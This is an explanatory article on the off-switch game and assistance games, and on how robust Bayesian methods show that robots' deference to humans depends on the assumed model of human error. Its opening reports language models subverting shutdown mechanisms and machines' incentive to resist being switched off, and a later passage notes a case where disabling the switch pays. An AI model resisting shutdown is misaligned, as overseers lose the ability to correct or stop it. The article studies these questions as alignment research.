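# How sensitive uncertainty-based alignment guarantees are to a wrong model of the human

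## Why uncertainty about human preferences should make a machine defer

Uncertainty-based alignment guarantees are theorems about a machine whose only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which does not know exactly what those preferences are. They give conditions under which the machine calculates that its best option is to let the person correct it or switch it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several Berkeley colleagues developed the best-known of these guarantees from 2016 on, in response to a problem with machines that pursue fixed objectives.

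A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stay on, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Banning it from disabling its off switch doesn't solve the problem. Russell (2019) points out in *Human Compatible* that a capable enough machine could obey the ban to the letter and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites an experiment in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

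Russell's remedy is a machine that aims only to realise human preferences, starts out uncertain about what they are, and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

### Beliefs, evidence and expected utility

The arguments are Bayesian, meaning that the machine holds its uncertainty as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule. The *prior* is its starting probability for each hypothesis. The *likelihood* gives the probability of each possible observation if a particular hypothesis is true. After an observation, the machine multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of that observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These revised probabilities are the *posterior*.

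In one of Russell's examples, a robot watches a woman, Harriet, accept the window seat an airline has given her without looking at the seat map. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that she prefers the aisle, and assumes that someone who prefers the aisle would skip the seat map 20 percent of the time and anyone else 80 percent. The posterior probability that she prefers the aisle is then (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.2. If the robot instead assumes that Harriet was in a hurry, so that even someone who prefers the aisle would skip the map 60 percent of the time, the same behaviour gives a probability of about 0.43.

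The *human model* is the assumed link between preferences and behaviour, here the 20 and 80 percent. It is the likelihood, and it matters as much as the prior. If either differs from the truth, statisticians call this *misspecification*. The worst case is when the model gives the truth zero probability.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. *Expected utility* is the average utility over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The machines in these theorems always choose the option with the highest expected utility.

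### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents her preferences. Only she observes θ, but both know the prior it is drawn from. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. The game was first called CIRL, after the paper's title, but the later name "assistance game" is more common.

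The name comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The older methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the machine, so it should interpret her actions differently.

In the paper's small example, Harriet and a robot make paperclips and staples. Harriet can make two items, while the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Russell (2019) sets θ to 0.49 in the slides for a talk. On her own, Harriet would then make two staples, worth $1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. A robot that assumed she was acting as she would alone would learn only that θ is below 0.5. Its mean estimate of θ would be 0.25, so it would make 90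 staples, worth $45.90 to her.

In the game's solution, Harriet makes one of each whenever her value for a paperclip lies between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, the robot responds with 50 of each, and she gets $50. She gives up two cents to send a signal worth about four dollars. The gain depends entirely on the robot interpreting her action by the same code she used to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ. Everything it learns from her therefore depends on the assumed human model.

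### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by the same researchers, reduces the assistance game to a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U. It can act at once without asking her. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can propose the action, wait, and abide by her answer, which is what *deference* means here. If she rejects the action, that amounts to switching the robot off.

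| Robot's choice | Human would approve | Human would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. Suppose first that she is perfectly rational, so that she approves when U is zero or more and rejects when it is negative. Two averages, both taken over the robot's beliefs, then settle everything:

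- A = E[max(U, 0)], the expected good the action might do, counting every harmful case as zero;
- B = E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm, counting every beneficial case as zero.

Acting at once is worth E[U], which equals A − B. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth A, because the human lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones. The *deference margin*, the value of deferring minus that of the better alternative, is therefore

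A − max(A − B, 0) = min(A, B).

If acting looks better to the robot than switching off, asking first avoids the expected harm B. If switching off looks better, asking first gains the expected good A. Neither A nor B can be negative. The paper's central theorem is therefore that a robot facing a rational human never loses by deferring, and strictly gains whenever it assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

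In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a robot that could book Harriet into an expensive hotel. The robot's belief about the net value of the booking is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, in which case the value is between 0 and 60 and averages 30, and a 40 percent chance that she rejects the booking, which gives 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. In the notation above, A is 18 and B is 8. If the range were −60 to 40, the robot would switch itself off if it couldn't ask, and deferring would again be worth 8 more.

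The robot's confidence affects the size of the margin in favor of deferring, but not its sign. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, reworks the hotel case with a belief uniform from −10 to 90, so that the robot is 90 percent sure Harriet would like the room. Booking at once is then worth 40, and deferring is worth 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs. The margin shrinks as the belief's average moves away from zero in either direction. It grows with the belief's spread and falls to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. When the average is exactly zero, the margin is about 0.4 times the standard deviation.

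Uncertainty alone would not make the robot defer. If the off switch worked at random, letting the action through with a fixed probability p whatever its value, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. In the hotel case, if Harriet decided by flipping a coin, deferring would be worth 5, against 10 for booking at once. The robot has a reason to wait only because her answer is correlated with U, and that correlation is an assumption of the human model.

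Benavoli and colleagues have since proved the result again in a more explicit game-theoretic form, in which the human tells the robot her preferences among options and the robot learns her utilities with standard machine-learning methods. A rational human still always keeps the robot under supervision.

### Deferring and the value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one about learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who is about to make a decision should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. If f ranges over the available options and E over the possible pieces of evidence, Good's inequality is

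Σ P(E) · max over f of E[f | E] ≥ max over f of E[f].

The left side is the expected value of looking at the evidence and then choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The option that looks best today will still be available after the evidence arrives, so the best option then will be worth at least as much as today's favourite is worth given that evidence. Averaged over all the evidence that might arrive, the value of today's favourite equals its value today, so the left side is at least as large as the right.

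Good's result holds only if gathering the evidence does not itself reduce utility and does not change the options or their utilities. The decision-maker must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule on the evidence. Neth argues that real machines may not meet this last condition, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system might malfunction.

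Good's setting resembles the off-switch game because Harriet's answer is evidence about U. However, Good's decision-maker chooses freely after learning something, while a robot that defers follows the answer even if its updated beliefs favor a different action. This makes no difference if Harriet is rational. If she rejects the hotel, the robot's belief about U becomes uniform from −40 to 0, with an average of −20, so it would cancel the booking anyway. If she approves, it would book anyway. But if she can make mistakes, the best action given her answer may differ from the one she chose, and Good's theorem covers only learning from her answer, not obeying it.

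### A person who chooses noisily

The commonest model of an imperfect human in this literature is the *Boltzmann-rational* one, who chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(utility/β). In the off-switch game she approves the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Harriet is perfectly rational at β = 0, and her decisions approach coin flips as β grows. A larger β means a noisier person in the off-switch paper, though many papers use β for the inverse quantity. The odds that she approves are exp(U/β) to 1. If β is 10 on the scale of the hotel example, Harriet approves a room worth 10 about 73 percent of the time, one worth −10 about 27 percent of the time, and one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time.

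The formula therefore assumes that people err often when little is at stake and hardly ever when a great deal is. This assumption is convenient for a safety argument, but it doesn't hold for a person who misreads the proposal or presses the wrong button, since those errors occur at the same rate whatever the stakes. The model came into the field from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers had used it since 2007 to allow for imperfect demonstrations. For any human who approves with probability π(U), deferring is worth E[π(U)·U] rather than A, and can be worth less than the better of acting and switching off.

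### What the proof takes as given about the person

The theorem for a rational human takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, and most of its substance is in its premises. The strongest premise is that the human never errs. Russell compares the rational human to the rigid beam of structural engineering, which does not exist but which engineers assume because it makes the calculation possible, and he adds that the human case is "probably much worse". As an exception to deference, he gives a self-driving car with a two-year-old passenger, who should not be able to switch the car off in the middle of a freeway.

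The prior sets which preferences are possible and how likely each one is. In the basic model, the robot's belief about U is the distribution from which U is drawn, so the robot may not know Harriet's taste but is never wrong about the range and frequency of tastes. The strict form of the theorem requires only that the robot give some probability to harm and some to benefit. If the robot's prior ruled out harm, B and the margin would both be zero, and the theorem would allow the robot to act at once.

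The argument also assumes that the human knows what she is approving. In the model, she observes U itself, so she understands the plan and foresees its consequences, and the robot carries it out as promised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left uncertainty about the robot's plans to future work. They add in a footnote that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly would still need an off switch, because human and robot may well have different information about the world, and the robot might lack some fact that she has.

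The last assumptions concern what each side can do. Harriet can say yes or no, she always gets the chance to answer, and answering doesn't make her worse off. Russell relaxes the third of these. If an interruption does make her worse off, the robot asks only when its uncertainty is large enough to justify that loss. In the first hotel example, the robot books without asking if the loss is above 8, and in Neth's more confident version it does so if the loss is above 0.5. The game also assumes that her answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

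### Two guarantees

The name of this theorem is used for two different claims. The *deference guarantee* is that the robot will choose to defer. It concerns expected utilities computed from the robot's own prior and human model, so it can hold even when the robot is badly mistaken about the world. The *benefit guarantee* is that the human is in fact better off, which depends on her real preferences and behaviour. Russell (2022) lists the two separately in *If We Succeed*. He writes that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, under certain assumptions about which preferences its prior allows for and how the prior is biased. He also writes that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off.

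A robot can defer to a person without making her better off, and it can make her better off without deferring. Suppose Harriet approves whatever appears on her screen, but the robot models her as perfectly rational. The robot still computes a margin of 8 and defers. If the hotel is worth −20 to her, she approves it anyway and ends up 20 worse off than she would be without a robot. But if a robot knows for certain that she would value the room at 50, it benefits her by booking it without asking.

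If the human is rational and answers correctly, deferring gives her max(U, 0), which is at least as good as both U and 0 for every value of U. This holds whatever the robot believes about U. A wrong prior changes the margin the robot computes, but as long as the prior gives some probability to both harm and benefit, the robot asks and she gains or breaks even. If she can make mistakes, deferring is no longer at least as good for every value of U. The robot then has to weigh her errors against its own, using a prior and a human model that someone had to supply.

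The phrase "provably beneficial" belongs to the second guarantee, though people often use it for the first as well. Russell (2017) had already called in talks for AI research to reorient towards provably beneficial systems. In *Human Compatible* he uses the phrase as a chapter title and introduces it as "an aspiration rather than a promise". He would eventually like to see a proof that, roughly, a machine with a specified design will, with very high probability, behave in a way that is very close in value for humans to the best that any machine with the same physical and computational capabilities could manage, however intelligent it becomes. He wants a proof because he thinks good intentions, industry codes and legislation all fail too often to rely on when so much is at stake. He does call a particular robot provably beneficial, the one that makes paperclips and staples, but only "under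 the assumptions stated" and provided that Harriet plays the game correctly.

Neth sees a dilemma between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to any real machine or person, and weak assumptions, which apply widely but prove very little. Russell, in effect, answers as an engineer would. A proof about a rigid beam is useful if the forces it predicts would bend a real beam only slightly. If they would bend it a lot, the engineer starts again with a flexible beam of known stiffness. In the model of the human, the Boltzmann parameter β corresponds to stiffness, and someone likewise has to measure it and may get it wrong.

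## How statisticians measure sensitivity to a prior or a likelihood

The robot in these theorems computes with one prior and one human model, as though both were exact. Statisticians do the same in most of their work. Robust Bayesian analysis, as Berger describes it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, is the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, updates each one on the same evidence, and reports the *posterior range*, which is the lowest and highest values that the posterior quantity of interest takes. If every value in the range supports the same decision, it doesn't matter which prior in the class is right. Otherwise, the analyst has to gather more evidence or think harder about the prior.

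Suppose a robot is 90 percent sure that Harriet likes a plan. It assumes that she gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, whether or not she likes the plan. If the robot then sees her reject the plan, Bayes' rule puts the probability that she likes it at (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32 percent. The sensitivity of this result is how far the 32 percent would move if the 90 percent or the 5 percent were wrong.

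### Classes of priors

The measured sensitivity depends on which priors the class contains. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) surveys the main choices of class. Russell's hotel robot, whose prior is uniform from −40 to 60, illustrates how they differ.

A *parametric* class keeps the shape of the prior and varies a few numbers. For example, it might include every uniform belief of width 100 whose midpoint lies between 0 and 20. Such a class is easy to explain and compute with, but it may be too narrow. In this example, every prior gives zero probability to a loss of 80.

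A *quantile* class contains every prior that assigns specified probabilities to certain intervals. The designer might be willing to say only that the booking has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. People find such judgements natural, but the class then includes a prior that puts the whole 40 percent on a single enormous loss.

A *density-ratio* class consists of every prior whose curve, after rescaling, lies between a lower and an upper curve. It has computational advantages, though Pericchi warns that the two curves can be very difficult to assess. In the example of the rejected plan, such a class might allow the robot's prior odds of 9 to 1 to be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. The posterior odds are then also wrong by at most a factor of two, so the posterior probability ranges from 19 to 49 percent.

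An *ε-contamination* class consists of all priors of the form

(1 − ε) · base prior + ε · q.

Peter Huber first computed posterior ranges for this class in 1973. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, interpret ε as the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst considers possible. With ε at 0.1, the designer of the hotel robot keeps nine tenths of the uniform belief and lets an adversary place the last tenth. Berger and Berliner allow the contamination q to be any distribution, but they also consider restricting it to distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, or to those that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger later worked out the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities when q must have a single peak.

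Pericchi points out that people interpret these classes in two ways. Some want every prior in the class to be a belief that a sensible person could hold. Others care only about the upper and lower values and accept absurd individual priors. The disagreement matters because the most alarming results in this field depend on priors that look absurd.

### The bounds for arbitrary contamination

If q may be anything, the posterior range has a simple formula. Let L(θ) be the probability of the observed evidence if the person's preferences are θ. Let m be the average of L over the base prior, which is the evidence's prior probability under the base model. Let P0(C) be the base posterior probability of a set of preferences C, such as those under which she likes the plan.

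Contamination adds two terms. Let x be the contribution to the average of L over q from preferences inside C, and let y be the contribution from preferences outside it. The posterior probability of C is then

[(1−ε)·m·P0(C) + ε·x] / [(1−ε)·m + ε·(x + y)].

This fraction rises with x and falls with y. To make it as large as possible, an adversary would put all of q on the preference in C that makes the evidence most likely. Then y is zero and x is the largest value of L in C, so

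upper bound = [(1−ε)·m·P0(C) + ε·max over C of L] / [(1−ε)·m + ε·max over C of L].

To make the fraction as small as possible, the adversary would put all of q on the best-fitting preference outside C:

lower bound = (1−ε)·m·P0(C) / [(1−ε)·m + ε·max outside C of L].

If L has no largest value, its least upper bound replaces the maximum. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) gives both bounds in an equivalent form. The adversary chooses q after seeing the evidence and needs to put q's mass on only one point. The damage it can do depends on the size of ε·max L relative to (1−ε)·m, so contamination matters most when the base model assigned the evidence low probability.

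In Harriet's case, L is 0.05 if she likes the plan and 0.95 if she doesn't, so m is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. With 10 percent contamination, (1−ε)·m is 0.126 and (1−ε)·m·P0(C) is 0.0405. The upper bound on the posterior probability that she likes the plan is (0.0405 + 0.005) / (0.126 + 0.005), or 35 percent, and the lower bound is 0.0405 / (0.126 + 0.095), or 18 percent. Because there are only two possible preferences, the class contains every prior that puts the probability that she likes the plan between 81 and 91 percent. This range extends further below 90 percent than above it because a robot that is 90 percent sure can be overconfident by more than it can be underconfident.

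With a continuous range of preferences, restrictions on q can narrow the posterior range considerably. *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (Moreno, Martinez and Cano, 1996) gives an example in which an unknown quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and is measured once with noise of variance 1. The goal is to find the probability that the quantity is zero or less. If the measurement is 0, the base prior gives an answer of 50 percent. With ε at 0.2 and no restriction on q, the formulas above give a range of 35 to 65 percent, which is 30 points wide. The range shrinks to 21 points if q must match the base prior on three probabilities: 25 percent that the quantity is below −0.954, 50 percent that it is between −0.954 and 0.954, and 25 percent that it is above 0.954.

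Moreno and colleagues then look for the part of the prior that causes most of the remaining width. Contaminating the middle interval alone gives a width of 17 points, and contaminating either tail alone gives 3. One further judgement, that the quantity has a 25 percent chance of lying between −0.954 and 0, reduces the total width to 9 points. When the measurement is 1, however, the width stays at 14 points no matter how many further judgements the expert supplies about the tails. In this example, then, refining the prior helps most near zero, where the answer to the question changes. Moreno and colleagues also think people are usually less sure about the tails of a prior than about its middle, and suggest letting ε rise from about 0.1 in the middle to 0.4 in the tails.

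### Classes of human models

Pericchi considers error in the likelihood typically more important than error in the prior, although he would leave it to model selection and hypothesis tests. The example of Harriet's rejection supports his view. If the robot keeps its 90 percent prior but assumes an error rate of 20 percent instead of 5, the posterior probability that she likes the plan is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent. If the plan's benefit when she likes it equals its harm when she doesn't, a robot free to override her would drop the plan at any probability from 18 to 35 percent but go ahead at 69 percent.

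The comparison is a little unfair, because a jump from 5 to 20 percent is a bigger mistake than 10 percent contamination. A fairer test contaminates the human model by the same amount as the prior. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026) contaminates both for a family of regression models, using a share ε for the prior and a separate share η for the likelihood. If η is 0.1, nine tenths of Harriet's answers follow the assumed model and the other tenth may follow any pattern. The chance that she rejects a plan is then between 4.5 and 14.5 percent if she likes it, and between 85.5 and 95.5 percent if she dislikes it. The table gives the resulting probabilities that she likes the plan.

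| What the robot assumes | After a rejection | After an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% prior, 5% error rate | 32% | 99.4% |
| Same, prior contaminated by 10% | 18–35% | 98.8–99.5% |
| Same, human model contaminated by 10% | 30–60% | 98.2–99.5% |
| Same, both contaminated by 10% | 17–63% | 96.2–99.5% |
| 90% prior, 20% error rate | 69% | 97.3% |

After a rejection, contaminating the human model widens the range almost twice as much as contaminating the prior. The posterior odds that Harriet likes the plan are the prior odds multiplied by the chance that she rejects a plan she likes, divided by the chance that she rejects one she dislikes. That ratio is 0.05 to 0.95 in the base model, and it roughly triples if she rejects plans she likes 14.5 percent of the time. An error rate near zero is a strong assumption, which a small number of unexpected mistakes can undermine. Errors in the human model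 also compound, because it enters the odds again with every answer, while the prior enters only once. Changing the error rate from 5 to 20 percent multiplies the odds by 4.75 after one rejection and by about 107 after three independent ones.

Hardly any of the figures in the table change after an approval. The base model gave an approval a probability of 86 percent and a rejection 14 percent. Pericchi notes that classes of priors built around a base prior become less precise when the data conflict with it. People want an off switch for the case where a robot is confident in a bad plan and a human refuses it, and this is also the case where the robot's conclusions depend most on its assumptions.

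The analyst still has to choose ε and η. Caprio and colleagues suggest setting η to an upper bound on the fraction of observations that may be corrupt, if the analyst knows one, and treating ε as a tolerance for error in the prior. Otherwise they recommend reporting results over a grid of values. With spare data, the analyst can pick the smallest η for which the model's prediction intervals contain the truth as often as they should. For a model of human choice, the spare data would be a record of choices by people whose preferences the designer knew from another source, and such records are hard to get. Caprio and colleagues also find that when ε and η are both moderate, contaminating the prior and the likelihood has roughly the same effect as contaminating the model's predictions directly.

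### Giving the evidence less weight

A different approach keeps a single prior and likelihood but changes the updating rule. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of idealised data that the model would describe correctly. They therefore condition on the idealised data being close to the observed data, rather than on exactly the observed data, and call the result a *coarsened* posterior. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which grows as two distributions become easier to tell apart. The coarsened posterior is then well approximated by ordinary updating with the likelihood raised to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and α depends on how much corruption the analyst expects. Raising a likelihood to a power below one is called *tempering*.

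In Miller and Dunson's simplest example, an analyst wants to know whether an experiment with two outcomes has a success rate of exactly one half, and will tolerate a distortion of about 0.02. This sets α at 1,250. Suppose the true rate is one half, but corruption makes the data look like draws at a rate of 0.51. As the data accumulate, the ordinary posterior probability of one half falls to zero, while the coarsened one stays high. If the data look like draws at 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects one half. The coarsened posterior never counts the data as more than 1,250 observations, so some uncertainty always remains. Miller and Dunson say the method's main disadvantage is that it leaves too much uncertainty when the data are less corrupted than the analyst allowed for.

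Tempering what a robot learns from people also makes the robot harder to correct when its prior is wrong. If the robot raises the likelihood of Harriet's rejection to the power one half, its probability that she likes the plan is 67 percent instead of 32, because it gives less weight to her answer and more to its own prior. This is sensible if her answer was a mistake.

Other methods replace the likelihood with a loss function that limits the influence of any single odd observation. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, point out that the usual test of such methods considers only a vanishingly small amount of contamination, so it doesn't measure how much there is. Their method estimates the contaminated share along with the model. It works best when corrupt observations fall where data are unlikely under the model,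 as a reading of 500 would among heights in centimetres. Yes-or-no answers provide little information for this estimate, because a mistaken approval looks exactly like a sincere one.

### Derivatives of the posterior

In a model with many parameters, a full posterior range can take too much computation. Local sensitivity analysis is a cheaper substitute that measures how fast the posterior moves when the prior begins to move. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, mix a small share ε of another prior Q into the base prior P and define the sensitivity in the direction of Q as

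limit, as ε goes to 0, of d(posterior from P, posterior from mixture) / d(P, mixture).

Here d is a distance between distributions. The most common choice is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

For Harriet's rejection, the derivative of the robot's posterior with respect to the prior is 2.4, so lowering the prior from 90 to 89 percent lowers the posterior by about 2.4 percentage points. The derivative with respect to the error rate is 4.6, so a one-point change in the error rate moves the posterior nearly twice as far as a one-point change in the prior. Derivatives are reliable only for small changes. For a prior of 81 percent, a linear estimate using the derivative of 2.4 gives a posterior of about 10 percent, but the correct value is 18 percent.

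With continuous parameters and total variation distance, the worst direction is a prior concentrated on the best-fitting parameter value. The sensitivity in that direction is the likelihood at that value divided by m. Gustafson and Wasserman show that this sensitivity grows in proportion to n^(k/2) for n observations and k parameters, or n^5 for a preference model with ten parameters. This seems to imply that the prior matters more as data accumulate, although most people would expect the reverse.

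Sensitivity still grows when priors concentrated on a point are excluded. Gustafson and Wasserman obtain the same growth for a small density-ratio class around the base prior, whose members all look much like it. After many observations, the posterior concentrates in a tiny region around the best-fitting value. A prior that differs from the base prior only in that region is very close to it overall, yet it can produce a noticeably different posterior. If the analyst allows only normal priors with the same variance as the base prior, and the data are normal, sensitivity instead falls in proportion to 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that increases with the conflict between prior and data.

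More data may make the prior matter less or more, depending on which errors in the prior the analyst considers. Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, found that the sensitivity measure behaves sensibly with large amounts of data only if the class of errors becomes less rich as the number of parameters grows. For everyday use, Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, offers local diagnostics that are simple to calculate from the simulations statisticians already run to compute posteriors. One detects conflict between the prior and the data.

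### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) proves that the range of posterior values across a class of models can be as wide as possible, even when every model in the class is extremely close to the original. The paper begins with an example in which small errors in the model barely change the answer. A bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is about 91 percent. If the other coins actually land heads 49 percent of the time, the correct figure is about 92.5 percent. An analyst who believed that the bag held 100 coins and that the others were fair would still get about 91 percent.

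The difficulty appears when the outcomes are continuous, such as decimal numbers. Their first theorem mainly requires that the model's probability for any small interval of outcomes shrinks to zero as the interval shrinks, at a rate that holds for all parameter values. Most models with continuous outcomes meet this condition. Suppose the class includes every model within a fixed distance of the original, however small that distance is. The distance may be total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also treats two distributions as close if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. If the instruments record the data finely enough, the posterior range for any quantity of interest then covers every value possible under the original prior, regardless of the number of observations.

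A second theorem, from Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan's *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), concerns an analyst who can specify only finitely many features of the prior. In the example, the analyst estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The analyst specifies a prior for the distribution's first k moments (the average, the average square, and so on) and leaves everything else open. However large k is, the range of possible posterior means approaches the full interval from 0 to 1 as the measurements become finer.

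Two nearly identical models can give very different posterior estimates. Suppose an analyst observes a single number, 0.5, and wants to estimate the mean of the distribution it came from. Model A has a parameter between 0 and 1 that moves most of the probability towards one end of the interval or the other. With a uniform prior on the parameter, the posterior estimate of the mean is one half. Model B is identical except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where it multiplies the density by one billionth for every parameter value below 0.999. The gap is so narrow that the two models assign almost the same probability to every event. But in Model B only parameter values above 0.999 fit the observation at all well, so the posterior estimate is close to one. A third model with the opposite exception gives an estimate close to zero.

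Owhadi and colleagues answer the obvious objection that nobody would choose Model B, since its gap sits exactly where the data fell. They argue that the worst prior in any robust analysis depends on the data, including the one behind the ε-contamination bounds, so the objection would rule out robust analysis altogether. They also argue that such models are not isolated examples, and support this with a case that limits how unlikely a model may make the data.

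The analyst there wants the probability that a number between 0 and 1 is at least 3/4, and the prior fixes only the expected value of the distribution's mean, at 3/8. Before any data arrive, the highest possible probability is 1/2. Suppose every candidate distribution must give the data a probability within a factor c of some reference value. In the limit of fine measurement, the highest posterior probability is then 1/(1 + 1/c²). If c is 1, it stays at 1/2, but the analyst learns nothing, because every candidate predicts the data equally well. If c is 2, it rises to 0.8, and if c is 10, it rises to 0.99. If the factor applies to each of n observations separately, the highest posterior probability is 1/(1 + 1/c^(2n)), which quickly approaches 1 as n grows. Error in the likelihood compounds with each observation, as it did over Harriet's three rejections. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that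 learning and robustness conflict.

Owhadi and Scovel answered several critics in a blog post also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. One critic suggested dividing the continuous outcomes into a few bins. They agreed that this restores robustness if the bins are coarse enough, though the posterior then can't approach the truth as closely. The statistician Christian Hennig asked whether requiring smooth or single-peaked densities would exclude the sudden gaps. They replied by discussing a different kind of robustness, in which the data vary as well and the problem comes from priors that put very little probability near the truth. Hennig answered that a sensible Bayesian would avoid such priors. Owhadi and Scovel accepted this for a correct model with a bounded set of parameters, but said their results suggest that even a smooth prior isn't enough if the model is wrong. Requiring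 smoothness remains the most natural way to resist the theorems, but this exchange doesn't settle whether it would prevent the original kind of brittleness.

### Stability, and two meanings of "close"

Sprungk proved what looks like the opposite, that if the likelihood is never above one, the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/m times the distance between their priors. He proved a similar bound for changes to the likelihood, and versions of both bounds for several other distances. A small enough error in the prior or the likelihood therefore produces only a small error in the posterior.

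The bounds are conservative. For Harriet's rejection, 2/m is about 14, while the true sensitivity to the prior is 2.4. The bounds also weaken as m falls, which happens when the data are surprising or very numerous. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) adds lower bounds, which show that sensitivity generally does increase as m approaches zero.

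The stability and brittleness results are compatible because they use different measures of distance between likelihoods. Owhadi and colleagues call two models close if, for every parameter value, they give similar probabilities to all possible data, so a large disagreement about one narrow set of outcomes barely affects the distance. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and averages the gap between the two log-likelihoods at those data over the parameters, weighted by the prior. Models A and B are almost identical by the first measure but very far apart by Sprungk's, because their log-likelihoods at the observed point differ by about 21 for nearly every parameter value.

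A designer might test a human model by comparing its predictions with many real choices. This test measures closeness in the sense that permits brittleness, since behaviour to which the model assigns a low probability has little effect on the score. But the robot's conclusion depends on how likely the behaviour it observed is under each possible preference, and that behaviour may well be rare. The brittleness theorems can apply to a robot that learns from finely recorded movements, because those data are continuous.

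The theorems don't cover the off-switch game, because it has only two possible answers and recording a "no" more finely doesn't make it less probable. If the human model is within one percentage point of the truth, in total variation, the robot's posterior of 32 percent can move only to somewhere between 27 and 36 percent. The posterior stays this stable only while the model's error is small compared with the assumed probability of the answer. If the model may be wrong by five points, which is as large as Harriet's assumed error rate, the chance that she rejects a plan she likes could be anything from zero to 10 percent, and the posterior could be anything from zero to 50 percent.

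## How much human error the decision to defer survives

A robot that expects Harriet to always answer correctly never loses by asking her first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the usual qualification that this result degrades if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. The off-switch game is simple enough to show how quickly it degrades. Holding the robot's prior fixed and varying only its model of the human isolates the effect of human error. The deference guarantee depends on the mistakes the robot expects Harriet to make, while her actual mistakes affect the benefit guarantee.

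### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the stakes. She then lets good actions through with probability 1 − e and harmful ones with probability e. If A is the expected good and B the expected harm, as before, deferring is worth (1 − e)A − eB. Subtracting the better of acting and switching off, which is max(A − B, 0), leaves a deference margin of

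min(A, B) − e(A + B).

The robot therefore defers only if

e ≤ min(A, B) / (A + B).

The first term of the margin, min(A, B), is what the robot expects to lose by relying on its own judgement. The sum A + B is the average amount at stake, counting gains and losses alike, so e(A + B) is what the robot expects to lose through Harriet's mistakes. The robot defers if it expects to lose less through her mistakes than through its own.

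In Russell's hotel example, A is 18 and B is 8, so the robot defers up to an error rate of 8/26, or about 31 percent. If Harriet errs 5 percent of the time, deferring is worth 16.7, well above the 10 for booking at once. In Neth's version, where the belief runs from −10 to 90, A is 40.5 and B is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. The table adds two more beliefs.

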